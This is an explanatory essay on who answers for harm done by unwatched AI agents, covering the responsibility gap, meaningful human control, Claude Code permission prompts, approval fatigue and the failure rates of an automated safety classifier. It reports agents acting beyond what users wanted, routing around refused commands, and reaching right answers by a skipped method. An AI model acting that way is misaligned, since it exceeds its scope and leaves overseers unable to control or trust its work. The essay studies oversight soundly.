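# Can a human operator be responsible for an AI agent whose decisions go unseen?

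## What responsibility for an agent's actions requires

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal and a set of tools, then chooses and carries out the steps itself. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) identifies the premise behind such systems as the idea that a program need not be limited to actions a human operator has explicitly defined. Agents gather information, draft messages and carry out transactions, often with nobody watching. Under law, company policy and common opinion, a person or an organisation is still expected to answer for the results, and philosophers have argued for two decades over whether anyone can fairly be held responsible.

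Suppose an office manager asks an agent to tidy her company's shared files by removing duplicates, sorting the rest into folders and archiving anything old. The agent takes 300 steps in forty minutes. Each step is a tool call, meaning one action such as running a command, sending a message or changing a file. At step 187, while the manager is at lunch, it deletes a folder named "contracts (copy)". Despite its name, the folder held the only signed versions of a customer's contracts.

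The manager is the operator because she set the agent running, gave it instructions and can stop it. Her company is the deployer, the organisation under whose authority the agent works. The developer is the company that trained the model the agent runs on. The agent's scope is what she has permitted it to do, in this case tidy the shared files. Its reach is what its tools, passwords and access keys actually let it do. The agent works under her login, which also opens the payroll system and the backups, so its reach is much wider than its scope, though she may never have thought about that.

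### Four senses of "responsible"

Who is responsible for the lost contracts depends on what "responsible" means. It can mean having caused the loss. The manager's request was a cause, since without it the folder would still exist, but so was the bad name a colleague gave the folder years ago. "Responsible" can also mean having a duty to look after something. The company's IT administrator has a duty to maintain working backups, although he had no part in the lunchtime run and may not have known about it.

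A person can cause a loss without being to blame for it. If the manager had tried the agent on a test folder and found a promise in its documentation that every deletion was reversible, she would still be a cause of the loss, but few people would think she deserved reproach. Liability, the legal duty to compensate or be punished for harm, can also arise without blame, so the customer may have a claim against the company even if everyone there behaved sensibly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that some forms of legal liability need only fairly simple causal control over events, while criminal responsibility usually also needs knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

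A person can also deserve criticism when nobody is owed compensation. If the folder had been a true duplicate, nobody would have a loss to claim for, but the manager might still deserve criticism for letting an untested agent work on the company's only records.

### Control and knowledge

Blame is the most troublesome of the four senses of responsibility when nobody was watching. Philosophers traditionally attach two conditions to it, control and knowledge. Andreas Matthias, drawing on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, writes in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the particular facts surrounding it and can freely choose among suitable alternatives in light of those facts.

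The manager meets neither condition for step 187. She did not know that the agent was about to delete the folder, or that the folder mattered. She had a stop button, but it was useless to her in the canteen. Even at her desk, she might have seen only a line of text about removing a folder marked as a copy, and had about a second to object.

When she decided to start the agent, by contrast, she had plenty of alternatives. She could have sorted the files by hand, run the agent on a copy of the drive, asked for a list of proposed deletions first, or withheld the power to delete. Her control over that decision is therefore easy to establish, and the dispute is about her knowledge. She could not have known that the agent would delete this folder at this step, but she could have known that an agent asked to remove duplicates will delete things, that people name folders badly, and that some deletions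 are permanent. Whether she knew these things or merely ought to have found them out affects how much she is to blame, and the law draws a similar distinction between recklessness and negligence.

The operator might answer for two things, the step and the delegation. If she answers for the delegation, she is responsible for the risk to which she exposed other people's property, not for the deletion as though she had clicked "delete" herself. Her blame should then depend on the size of that risk and how hard it would have been to take the precautions she skipped. A catastrophic step 187 can follow from a reasonable delegation, just as the drive can end up in good order after a reckless one.

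### Matthias's argument for a gap

Matthias argued that for a growing class of machines nobody meets the conditions at all. His argument comes down to five premises:

1. Nobody can justly answer for an outcome over which they lacked sufficient control.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from manufacturer to operator, because it specifies what the machine will do in normal use.
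3. A learning machine changes its own rules of behaviour while it works, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Human supervision often cannot make up for this, because the machine has more information than the supervisor, or works too fast, or because supervision would cost too much.
5. Society will not give such machines up, since simpler ones cannot do the same work.

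It follows that there will be more and more machine actions for which no person can justly answer. This is the responsibility gap.

A candle illustrates how responsibility worked before machines could learn. If someone uses a candle properly and burns the house down, they are responsible, because everyone understands what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users don't expect candles to explode. Matthias then imagines a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer built a sound learning procedure, perhaps one that provably approaches the shortest average waiting time, but it could not have predicted this wait, which resulted from settings the system had adjusted itself. Matthias does not think good average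 performance answers the complaint, because an average guarantees nothing about any single ride.

The premise about supervision closely fits the lunchtime agent. Matthias discusses a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist, and remarks that nobody would need it if an expert were there to check every diagnosis. Likewise, the agent saves a manager little work if she inspects its 300 file operations one by one. Matthias also observes that autonomous agents, including programs that index the internet, act outside the "observation horizon" of their creators, who may learn of a fault only much later.

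The premise about learning fits present-day agents less well, because the model behind an agent normally stays fixed during a job, whereas the lift rewrites its own rules. Agents are still hard to predict. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which applies Matthias's argument to current agents, attributes this to the mixture of instructions from different sources, text that the model itself generates, and the effects of tools, other agents and the surroundings. It concludes that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control. That is true, but Matthias's argument depends on the stronger claim that nobody had *enough* control. Responsibility does not require complete control, since employers are responsible for whom they send to do what even though they never have complete control over a new recruit.

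Matthias's footnotes reveal two further weak points in his argument. In one footnote, he grants that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning of their dangers, but sets this aside as a different point. For the office manager it is the main point, because it concerns the decision to delegate rather than what happens during the ride. In another footnote, he says the paper will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together. If the two are separated, the customer could still be compensated even if no one can be blamed.

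### Replies to the gap

Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher who works on autonomous weapons, disputes the claim that nobody had enough control. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, summarise this kind of argument: people who deploy a machine that is "predictably unpredictable" are clearly responsible for the harm, because they could have declined to use it for the task. The usual objection is that refusal becomes a bad policy as such systems grow safer and more useful, but this objection is weak in the office case, because the manager could have kept most of the agent's benefit while limiting the risk, for example by having it work on a copy of the drive. However, Himmelreich's argument only establishes responsibility for delegating the task, which won't satisfy anyone who wants to hold someone responsible for the deletion itself.

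Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), where he argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can take in new technologies. John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, sets out Tigard's reasoning as a dilemma. Either responsibility traces back to some human, in which case there is no gap, or it does not, in which case there is no fitting subject of blame and the demand for one is misplaced. This will not console the customer, because being told that it is a mistake to want someone to blame is close to what Matthias feared. Tigard has a better, more practical suggestion. Vallor and Vierkant report his point that people already answer for creatures they cannot predict, such as dogs that bite, and that those affected by an AI system can demand that it do better in future. The comparison also suggests that,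 just as an owner knows more about a dog after its first bite, a manager who has already lost one folder to an agent knows more about the risk and has a much weaker excuse the second time.

Peter Königs concedes more to Matthias. According to Champagne's *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but denies that the gaps need be a problem. Champagne calls this incoherent, comparing a responsibility gap that troubles nobody to a calamity that bothers nobody. But his argument rests on the meaning of words, so it cannot show how much is lost in a given case, which seems to depend on the harm. When the harm involves a folder of contracts, money and an apology may be all that anyone wants. Vallor and Vierkant imagine an autonomous vehicle that ploughs through a camp of homeless people to avoid a traffic jam. They argue that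 a corporate fine without targeted moral blame would satisfy neither the victims nor society's sense of justice.

Vallor and Vierkant argue that imperfect knowledge and control are not enough to remove responsibility. Psychological research suggests that people often do not know why they act and control their conduct less than they suppose, yet they still hold one another responsible. Their own diagnosis is a lack of vulnerability. Software feels no reproach, and large organisations spread the work so thinly that the humans involved seldom have to face the people they have harmed.

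### Meaningful human control

If someone can be responsible for a delegation, the next question is what conditions the delegation must meet for them to be held responsible fairly. The most developed proposal comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments called for "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven first argue that a person's presence in the loop is not enough. Someone whose job is to push a button whenever a light goes on is in the loop but controls very little. Approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without reading them after many routine ones, can leave an office worker with similarly little control. They instead propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

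The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so that it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly but was actually detecting snow in the background. The file-tidying agent may have the same defect. The manager wants duplicates removed because nothing is lost by removing them. The agent tracks that reason if it compares the contents of two folders before deleting one, but not if it relies on the word "copy" in a folder's name. In the second case, its 186 earlier steps may all have been correct only because the names happened to be accurate, so a clean record up to that point is weak evidence of control.

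The tracing condition requires that the system's actions lead back to at least one human who helps design or use it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that other people may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases like that of the drunk driver, who is in no state to make decisions at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, the manager's absence at step 187 does not in itself excuse her if she knowingly chose to be absent at the start of lunch.

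The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the developer's engineers know that the agent deletes files permanently, but assume that customers will take care of their own data. Suppose the manager accepts that the files are her job, but believes that deleted items go to a recycle bin. Neither has both kinds of understanding, so on this account there is a real responsibility gap. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) cites a similar legal view from Fraser and Suzor, who hold that coherent accountability requires the same party to have knowledge and the ability to control at the same time. The company could try to close the gap with a policy that makes the manager answerable for everything the agent does, but that would risk making her what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control.

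Since operators need only be "in a position to understand", they cannot escape responsibility by leaving the manual unread. This condition also requires designers to build systems that users can inspect without undue difficulty, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue with the example of a pilot who must check the cockpit before relying on it. If the manager could not have learned from any reasonable amount of reading that deletions were permanent, responsibility lies with the developer rather than with her.

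Agents challenge this account in a way that lifts and missiles did not. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026), a paper on military agents, stresses that these agents can decide when to seek human input, and argues that this makes human judgement ineffectual in the parts of an operation where they work. In the office, an instruction to "ask me if you are unsure" lets the agent decide what counts as unsure, and at step 187 the folder's name gave it no reason for doubt. The instruction is still worth giving, but the manager can rely on it only as far as she has grounds to trust the agent's threshold for asking.

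### Two questions for any case

These conditions yield two questions to put to any case in which an agent does harm unobserved.

A formal right to intervene does not establish that an operator could see and stop an agent's actions. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, count oversight as meaningful only when the responsible party has the information, authority and time to stop or correct an action before harm occurs. The manager had the authority throughout, but while she was in the canteen she lacked the information and the time.

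Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) lists adequate knowledge of a system's capabilities and limitations among the components of effective oversight, alongside observation, control and timely intervention. Knowledge is the only one of these that the manager could have had in full before she left her desk. She needed to know that the agent could delete files, whether anyone could get them back, and what else it could access with her login, but she did not need to foresee step 187.

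## Permission prompts in Claude Code

The office manager could not object to step 187 because she did not know it was coming. An obvious remedy is step-by-step approval, in which the agent must ask a person before each action of a given kind. Claude Code, a programming agent, is a useful test of this approach. Anthropic, which makes both the agent and the Claude models it runs on, has published figures on how people answer the agent's requests.

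A programmer gives Claude Code a task in ordinary language, such as finding the cause of a crash, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands on the programmer's machine. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists several modes that differ in how much the agent may do without asking. In manual mode, the agent can read files in its working folder without asking, but it stops before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system, which can do anything from listing a folder to erasing a disk). The programmer sees the proposed command and can allow it, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop asking about commands of that kind. Manual was the starting mode until August 2026, when Anthropic began to replace it.

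Approval of this sort appears to satisfy both traditional conditions for blame, knowledge and control, because the prompt names the action and nothing happens until the person answers. If the office manager's agent had worked this way, a prompt about deleting "contracts (copy)" would have waited on her screen until she came back from lunch, and clicking "allow" would have made the deletion her own act. She would then be responsible for the deletion as well as for the delegation. Her company might also like having a named person who approved each risky action. But a click makes someone responsible in this way only if they read the prompt and could tell from it what was about to happen.

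### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the text on the screen had changed.

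Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command and 910 approved it. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic tested auto mode on the same commands. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews actions in the person's place and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%, and did no worse in long sessions than in short ones.

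Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people refused 6 that the check had allowed. The number of commands on which they agreed can be found by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Human review alone stopped 143 dangerous commands, the check alone would have stopped 937, and the two together would have stopped 943. Adding human review to the check would therefore have raised the share stopped by 0.6 percentage points, a small gain even given how seldom people refused. If their refusals had been unrelated to the check's mistakes, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that it let through, but they caught 6. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people were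 more likely to miss the commands that the check also missed, which makes human review less useful as a backup.

The usual explanation for such results is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes as people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why roughly five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command near the start of a session, when they had seen few prompts. Perhaps they did not expect danger, could not read the command, or assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. Rested reviewers in this experiment did only somewhat better than tired ones, so breaks and shorter sessions would not on their own have made these approvals into real decisions.

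### What careful reading would cost

To see why people stop reading permission prompts, suppose for illustration that an agent asks for permission 200 times in a day and a programmer needs 30 seconds to read each command, work out what it would do and decide. Reviewing all 200 would take an hour and forty minutes, while spending two seconds on each would take under seven minutes. If one of the 200 is dangerous, the careful reader spends almost all of the extra time checking harmless commands, with no signal beforehand about which prompt deserves the attention.

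Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. One interviewee who read and approved permission requests by hand called it exhausting. Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. A third had worried about permissions at first, but stopped caring after noticing that the requests were all similar. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true figure is higher.

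Even half a minute may not be enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 paper on how agents handle files, examined 290 reports and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 31 of these, it attributes the problem to prompts that show a command without its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, and users would have to read the script to know what that is. Reading the prompt more carefully would not tell them, and it is hard to blame someone for approving a command that gave no hint of the harm.

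Refusing a request also has limits, because the agent can pursue the same goal with a different command unless the operator can rule out the goal itself. One person whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests while debugging. The agent stopped asking and took another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether that route respected the boundary the refusals were meant to set.

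### How people use the prompts

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. The figure in the March post was 93%. Neither number shows carelessness by itself, because most prompts concern safe, routine commands that an attentive reader would also approve. The experiment is better evidence because it fixed the right answer in advance. Users refuse 3% of prompts of all kinds, while testers who had already answered 50 prompts refused about 5% of clearly dangerous ones. The populations differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that late in a session the content of a prompt had little effect on the answer.

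Many users had already stopped answering prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything. Operators with such broad rules are still formally in manual mode, so a company that treated manual mode as evidence of oversight would count them as overseeing the agent.

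The same users behave differently when Claude Code presents a plan, a description of what it will do before it starts. They reject 39% of plans. The programmer makes one decision for the whole job, about whether the approach is right, which is something programmers have views on. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than safety, but people do seem to be reading the plans. However, approving a plan does not make its steps visible. The office manager would have approved "remove duplicate folders" without hesitation, and the contracts would still have been lost.

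Anthropic's other set of usage data comes from a study it published in February 2026, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which compared new and experienced users. As jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic* summarises the results, people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 or more did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from about 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent between messages from the user.)

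Experienced users do not interrupt the agent less, which suggests that they have not merely grown lazy. Anthropic's interpretation, quoted in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, is that with experience people stop reviewing each action, let the agent run, and intervene when needed. On this view, their attention does more good because a person who watches the work unfold can notice that the agent has misunderstood the task, which no single command would reveal. The typical turn lasts only about 45 seconds, so watching is often feasible.

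The same figures have more ordinary explanations. Someone who approves every action can refuse a prompt instead of interrupting, so interruptions should rise when prompts disappear even if vigilance stays the same. The study also compared people with different amounts of experience, and those who reach 750 sessions may always have been more confident or more skilled than those who gave up after twenty. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reposts the study, includes Anthropic's caveat that part of the shift may reflect users changing a default that never suited them.

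In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents why they step in. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way. Just over half stepped in because it had changed more than they asked, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. These results support Anthropic's argument when the problem is the agent's general direction. They are much less reassuring about a single irreversible action, which may be over before anyone watching has understood it. The longest stretches of unattended work that Anthropic recorded also exceeded 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

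Having people decide at the start of the job does not always help either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Ting Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Yan compared having people approve each action, having a model review the actions, and having people write rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The advance rules stopped less overreach than either of the other two methods. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decisions until the agent was about to act, and people then explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached. Higher-level oversight evidently requires an operator who is willing to make decisions at that level.

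### How far to trust the figures

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the experiment to justify a change that lets the agent work longer without interruption. In the same post, it advertises that users of auto mode on its business plans ship about 25% more code contributions. This commercial interest is a reason for caution about how Anthropic framed the experiment and which results it published. But Anthropic also reported that its own earlier safeguard had stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, an unflattering result for a vendor to disclose.

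With more than a thousand testers, the 13.6% could be off by chance by only about two points in either direction. A larger doubt is whether the testers behaved like people at work. They had no code of their own to lose, and 82.2% of respondents to the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they grant permission more readily in a controlled or isolated environment. That would make the testers look more careless than real operators, though knowing that someone was evaluating them should have made them more careful. It is also unclear how well they could read shell commands, because Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text and "developers" in the caption of its chart. Nor does Anthropic say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and some of the drop from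 17% to 5% would reflect that difference between testers rather than fatigue.

The automated check may also have done better on the dangerous command than it would in ordinary use, because that command was clearly dangerous and real cases are often arguable. In the March post, Anthropic reported testing an earlier version of the check on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the check let 17% of them through. Anthropic called that "the honest number" and conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August experiment is consistent with this, but it indicates that such careful people are rare, at least among paid testers.

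The weakest part of the case is a comparison of real sessions. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review and had a model grade them for harm. An action as severe as damage to a live production system, which the user had not explicitly requested, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual mode for sensitive work, and the August post recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems. If people followed that advice, manual sessions would contain more opportunities for serious damage, and the gap could appear even if both kinds of review worked equally well. Both percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they are poor estimates of how often harm occurs in general.

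No independent team appears to have repeated the swapped-prompt experiment. Yan's experiment is the most similar, and it suggests the same about human approvals. The surveys do too, though they rely on self-reports. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of their respondents often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The figure was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. But respondents did distinguish between risks to some extent. They were least likely to approve requests to read passwords and other sensitive files without close review (21%) and most likely to do so for access to the internet and connected tools (36%).

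Some of the decline in checking may be reasonable, since a person has grounds to look less closely at an agent that has behaved well fifty times. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that reviewers' comments on agent-written code fell by 28% as approvals rose. The paper describes this drop as larger than growing trust would justify, but acknowledges that trust may be part of the cause. The cause matters for blame because a reviewer who relaxed in response to a good record can give that as a reason afterwards, unlike one who merely stopped looking.

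The evidence makes it likely that routine approval catches only a minority of dangerous actions, but the exact figure of 13.6% comes from one test environment.

### Asking a tiring reviewer less often

If a reviewer's attention runs out, a system that asks about everything may be less safe than one that asks about less. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this in a simulation, using an assumed reviewer rather than real people.

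Turan took 125 possible agent actions, chosen to be difficult, and labelled each as safe, in need of approval, or forbidden. A language model gave most of them a risk score, with fixed rules scoring the clear cases. The system asks the reviewer about any action that scores above a threshold and lets the rest run, so lowering the threshold means asking more often. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests passes a capacity C, then becomes less reliable with each further one. After n requests, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

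r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)).

With a capacity of 25, for instance, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, 60% at the 45th, and only 20% from the 65th onwards. The best threshold for requesting permission therefore lies between two extremes. If the system asks too rarely, dangerous actions run without review, and if it asks too often, they reach a reviewer already worn out by harmless requests.

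| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that the pattern follows directly from the assumed fatigue. The percentages are a poor guide for choosing settings, because Turan labelled two-thirds of the actions in the set dangerous, while nearly all actions in everyday work are harmless. The result is also limited because Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, so asking less can save a great deal of attention. The testers in Anthropic's experiment started at about 17%. For people like them, fewer prompts would help only a little unless the prompts also became easier to judge.

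Several proposals aim at both problems. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer, and Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity have identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests splitting long or high-stakes jobs into shifts, rotating people between tasks, adding deliberate friction and flagging approvals that look careless. Wu and colleagues recommend that prompts show which files an action will affect and how. Their survey gives this some support, since developers who inspected line-by-line displays of code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. This is a correlation, however, and those developers may just be more careful in general.

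Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, responds to Anthropic's announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepts that constant confirmation does not produce safe behaviour, but points out that the automated check still missed 11% of the commands. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. In the office case, this means reducing the agent's reach to bring it closer to its scope, so that less depends on a person or a classifier catching step 187.

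### Who answers for what the check lets through

In auto mode, an operator usually learns of an action only if the check blocks it and the agent finds no other way forward. Any action the check allows goes ahead unseen, including dangerous ones it misses. The operator did not know about these actions and could not refuse them, so the argument that operators are responsible for each step because they approved it no longer applies. Operators can still be responsible for how they delegated the work, including the task they set, the access they gave the agent and the mode they let it run in.

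Anthropic's share of the responsibility grows correspondingly. It wrote the default rules about what to block, and it chose how many dangerous actions to let through in return for fewer interruptions. In the March tests, the version Anthropic deployed wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of the 52 real dangerous ones. A stricter version missed 6.6% but wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The choice may well have been sensible, since people who face constant false alarms tend to turn the checks off. But Anthropic knew the error rates when it chose, so it had both the knowledge and the control needed to be fairly held responsible.

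According to the March post, in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as covering the action. Its interpretation of the operator's words had replaced the operator's decision. A company that later cited those words as proof that the operator had agreed would be making the same mistake.

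Operators still bear some responsibility. Anthropic publishes the check's error rates and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Someone who reads this and still lets an agent change a live customer database without reviewing its work is in a position to understand the risk, as the tracing condition requires. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) writes that any mishap was "on me" when he had switched auto mode on deliberately and knew what it did. He regards a default differently because it also applies to people who never thought about it.

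The number of those people is growing. Auto mode is the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions in current versions of Claude Code, and in October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most of its Claude apps. Many users of those apps do not write software and have never seen an error rate for a classifier. A notice on the screen is a weak way to help them understand auto mode, because people often dismiss notices without reading them. For these users, more of the responsibility should rest with Anthropic, which set the default, and with employers. An organisation's administrators can fix the starting mode for everyone or turn auto mode off, and they often decide which systems an agent can reach. The law may also require employers to name a competent overseer, as the EU AI Act does for some uses.

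The old prompts did not necessarily keep responsibility where it belonged. If an employer knows that people approve most dangerous commands and keeps the prompts anyway to have a record of who clicked "allow", the prompts protect the employer and turn the operator into a moral crumple zone. Developers appear to sense a similar risk. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 46% worried that others would hold them responsible for code they did not fully understand or no longer felt was theirs.

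But some of the people who click through prompts know what they are doing. Among developers in that survey who were aware of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness may not have caused the habit, but it weakens the excuse, because a person who knows that agents sometimes do harm, and that they themselves no longer read the prompts, is closer to recklessness than to an honest oversight. They chose to keep working under a safeguard they had stopped using when they could have restricted the agent's access, worked on a copy or turned on the automated check.

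## Scientists and programmers who review an agent's work

An operator who stops approving each step can still check the work before relying on it. A scientist decides whether to publish a figure an agent produced, and a programmer decides whether to add an agent's code to a product. This later decision gives them another chance to meet the conditions of control and knowledge. Review would have come too late for the office manager, because it cannot undo a permanent deletion. But much of what agents produce does no harm until somebody uses it, and a person who reviews such work competently could fairly be held responsible for it even though nobody watched the agent produce it.

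### A right answer from the wrong method

For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh of Data & Society observed a team of biologists and computer scientists in a computational biology laboratory in late 2025. The team tests whether agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can do ordinary laboratory tasks in a way that scientists would accept. It gives an agent a repeatable task, such as running an analysis or plotting a result, and examines the output and logs afterwards. The team does not watch the agents continuously, so the fieldwork mostly concerns the review of finished work by experts who already have a correct answer to compare it with.

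Passi and Singh distinguish between what the user wants (the goal), the steps the agent breaks it into (the plan), and what the agent then does with its tools (the execution). An agent can misunderstand the goal and plan the wrong thing, or it can depart from a sound plan while carrying it out. Passi and Singh call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent did the goal-plan-execution gap.

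One task used video of fruit flies exposed to a small light. Tracking software estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame, and the agent had to compare the flies' movement with the light on and off. The scientists expected it to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent's values fell within the permitted margin of error, so the team initially thought it had succeeded. When they reviewed its method, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed.

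Suppose five flies have average speeds of 7, 9, 12, 15 and 17 millimetres per second. The group average is 12, so an agent that looks only at the third fly gets the right answer, while one that looks only at the last gets an answer 42% too high. In the laboratory, the goal was clear and the output was acceptable, but the agent had skipped the step that made the output trustworthy. It had the same defect as a file-tidying agent that relies on the word "copy" in a folder's name, and a scientist who checked only the output would have had no reason to reject it.

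Experts can quickly check more than the final number. In another task, the agent had to label each moment of a fly's walk by whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so one line should rise as the other falls, and if it doesn't, something has gone wrong. But Ryo also described an error that this plot would miss. The programming language Python numbers items from 0 and MATLAB numbers them from 1, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can shift every label by one frame, and the code will still run and the plot will still look plausible.

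A full record of the run might reveal such errors, but few people have time to read one. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was given one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading. Even with such records, users often cannot tell why an agent chose a tool or changed its approach. Asking the agent to explain itself is quicker, but its explanation may be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

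The scientists could probably have prevented the fly error by telling the agent to average each fly separately. The team debated how much of the method to include in the agent's instructions, partly because a detailed prompt might spoil the test by giving away the solution. Ordinary users don't have to worry about spoiling a test, but they have to know in advance which steps an agent might get wrong. Spelling out every step would remove much of the benefit of delegating.

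The fieldwork describes selected cases from one team, so it does not establish how often such errors occur. It shows that even an expert who has the correct answer can accept a result that the agent reached by luck, and most users have no correct answer to check against.

### What experienced programmers check

Programmers have had more practice than most people at reviewing agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and all but one used agents several times a week.

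These developers set limits for the agent in advance, planned the work with it and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched it run. They mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, and those who tried to correct an agent partway through found that this worked poorly. One preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again. Most of the checking therefore came at the end, where Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts the developers took.

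Several developers treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. One looked at the plan and the result, and said, "I don't care what it does in between." This assumes that agents follow their plans, but the agent in the fly task skipped a step that any sound plan would have included. Reading the plan closely doesn't show a developer where the agent later departed from it.

Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with what it should be. One participant argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code. This would let people base their decisions on something they can understand, but it works only if the tests cover everything that matters. The laboratory's margin of error was in effect a test, and the one-fly analysis passed it.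 Tests of the finished program also cannot show what else the agent did while writing it, such as deleting a file elsewhere.

As another shortcut, developers skimmed summaries of changes or asked the agent to diagram how data moved through the program. This works reasonably well for noticing that a whole component is missing, but it is a poor way to find one wrong line.

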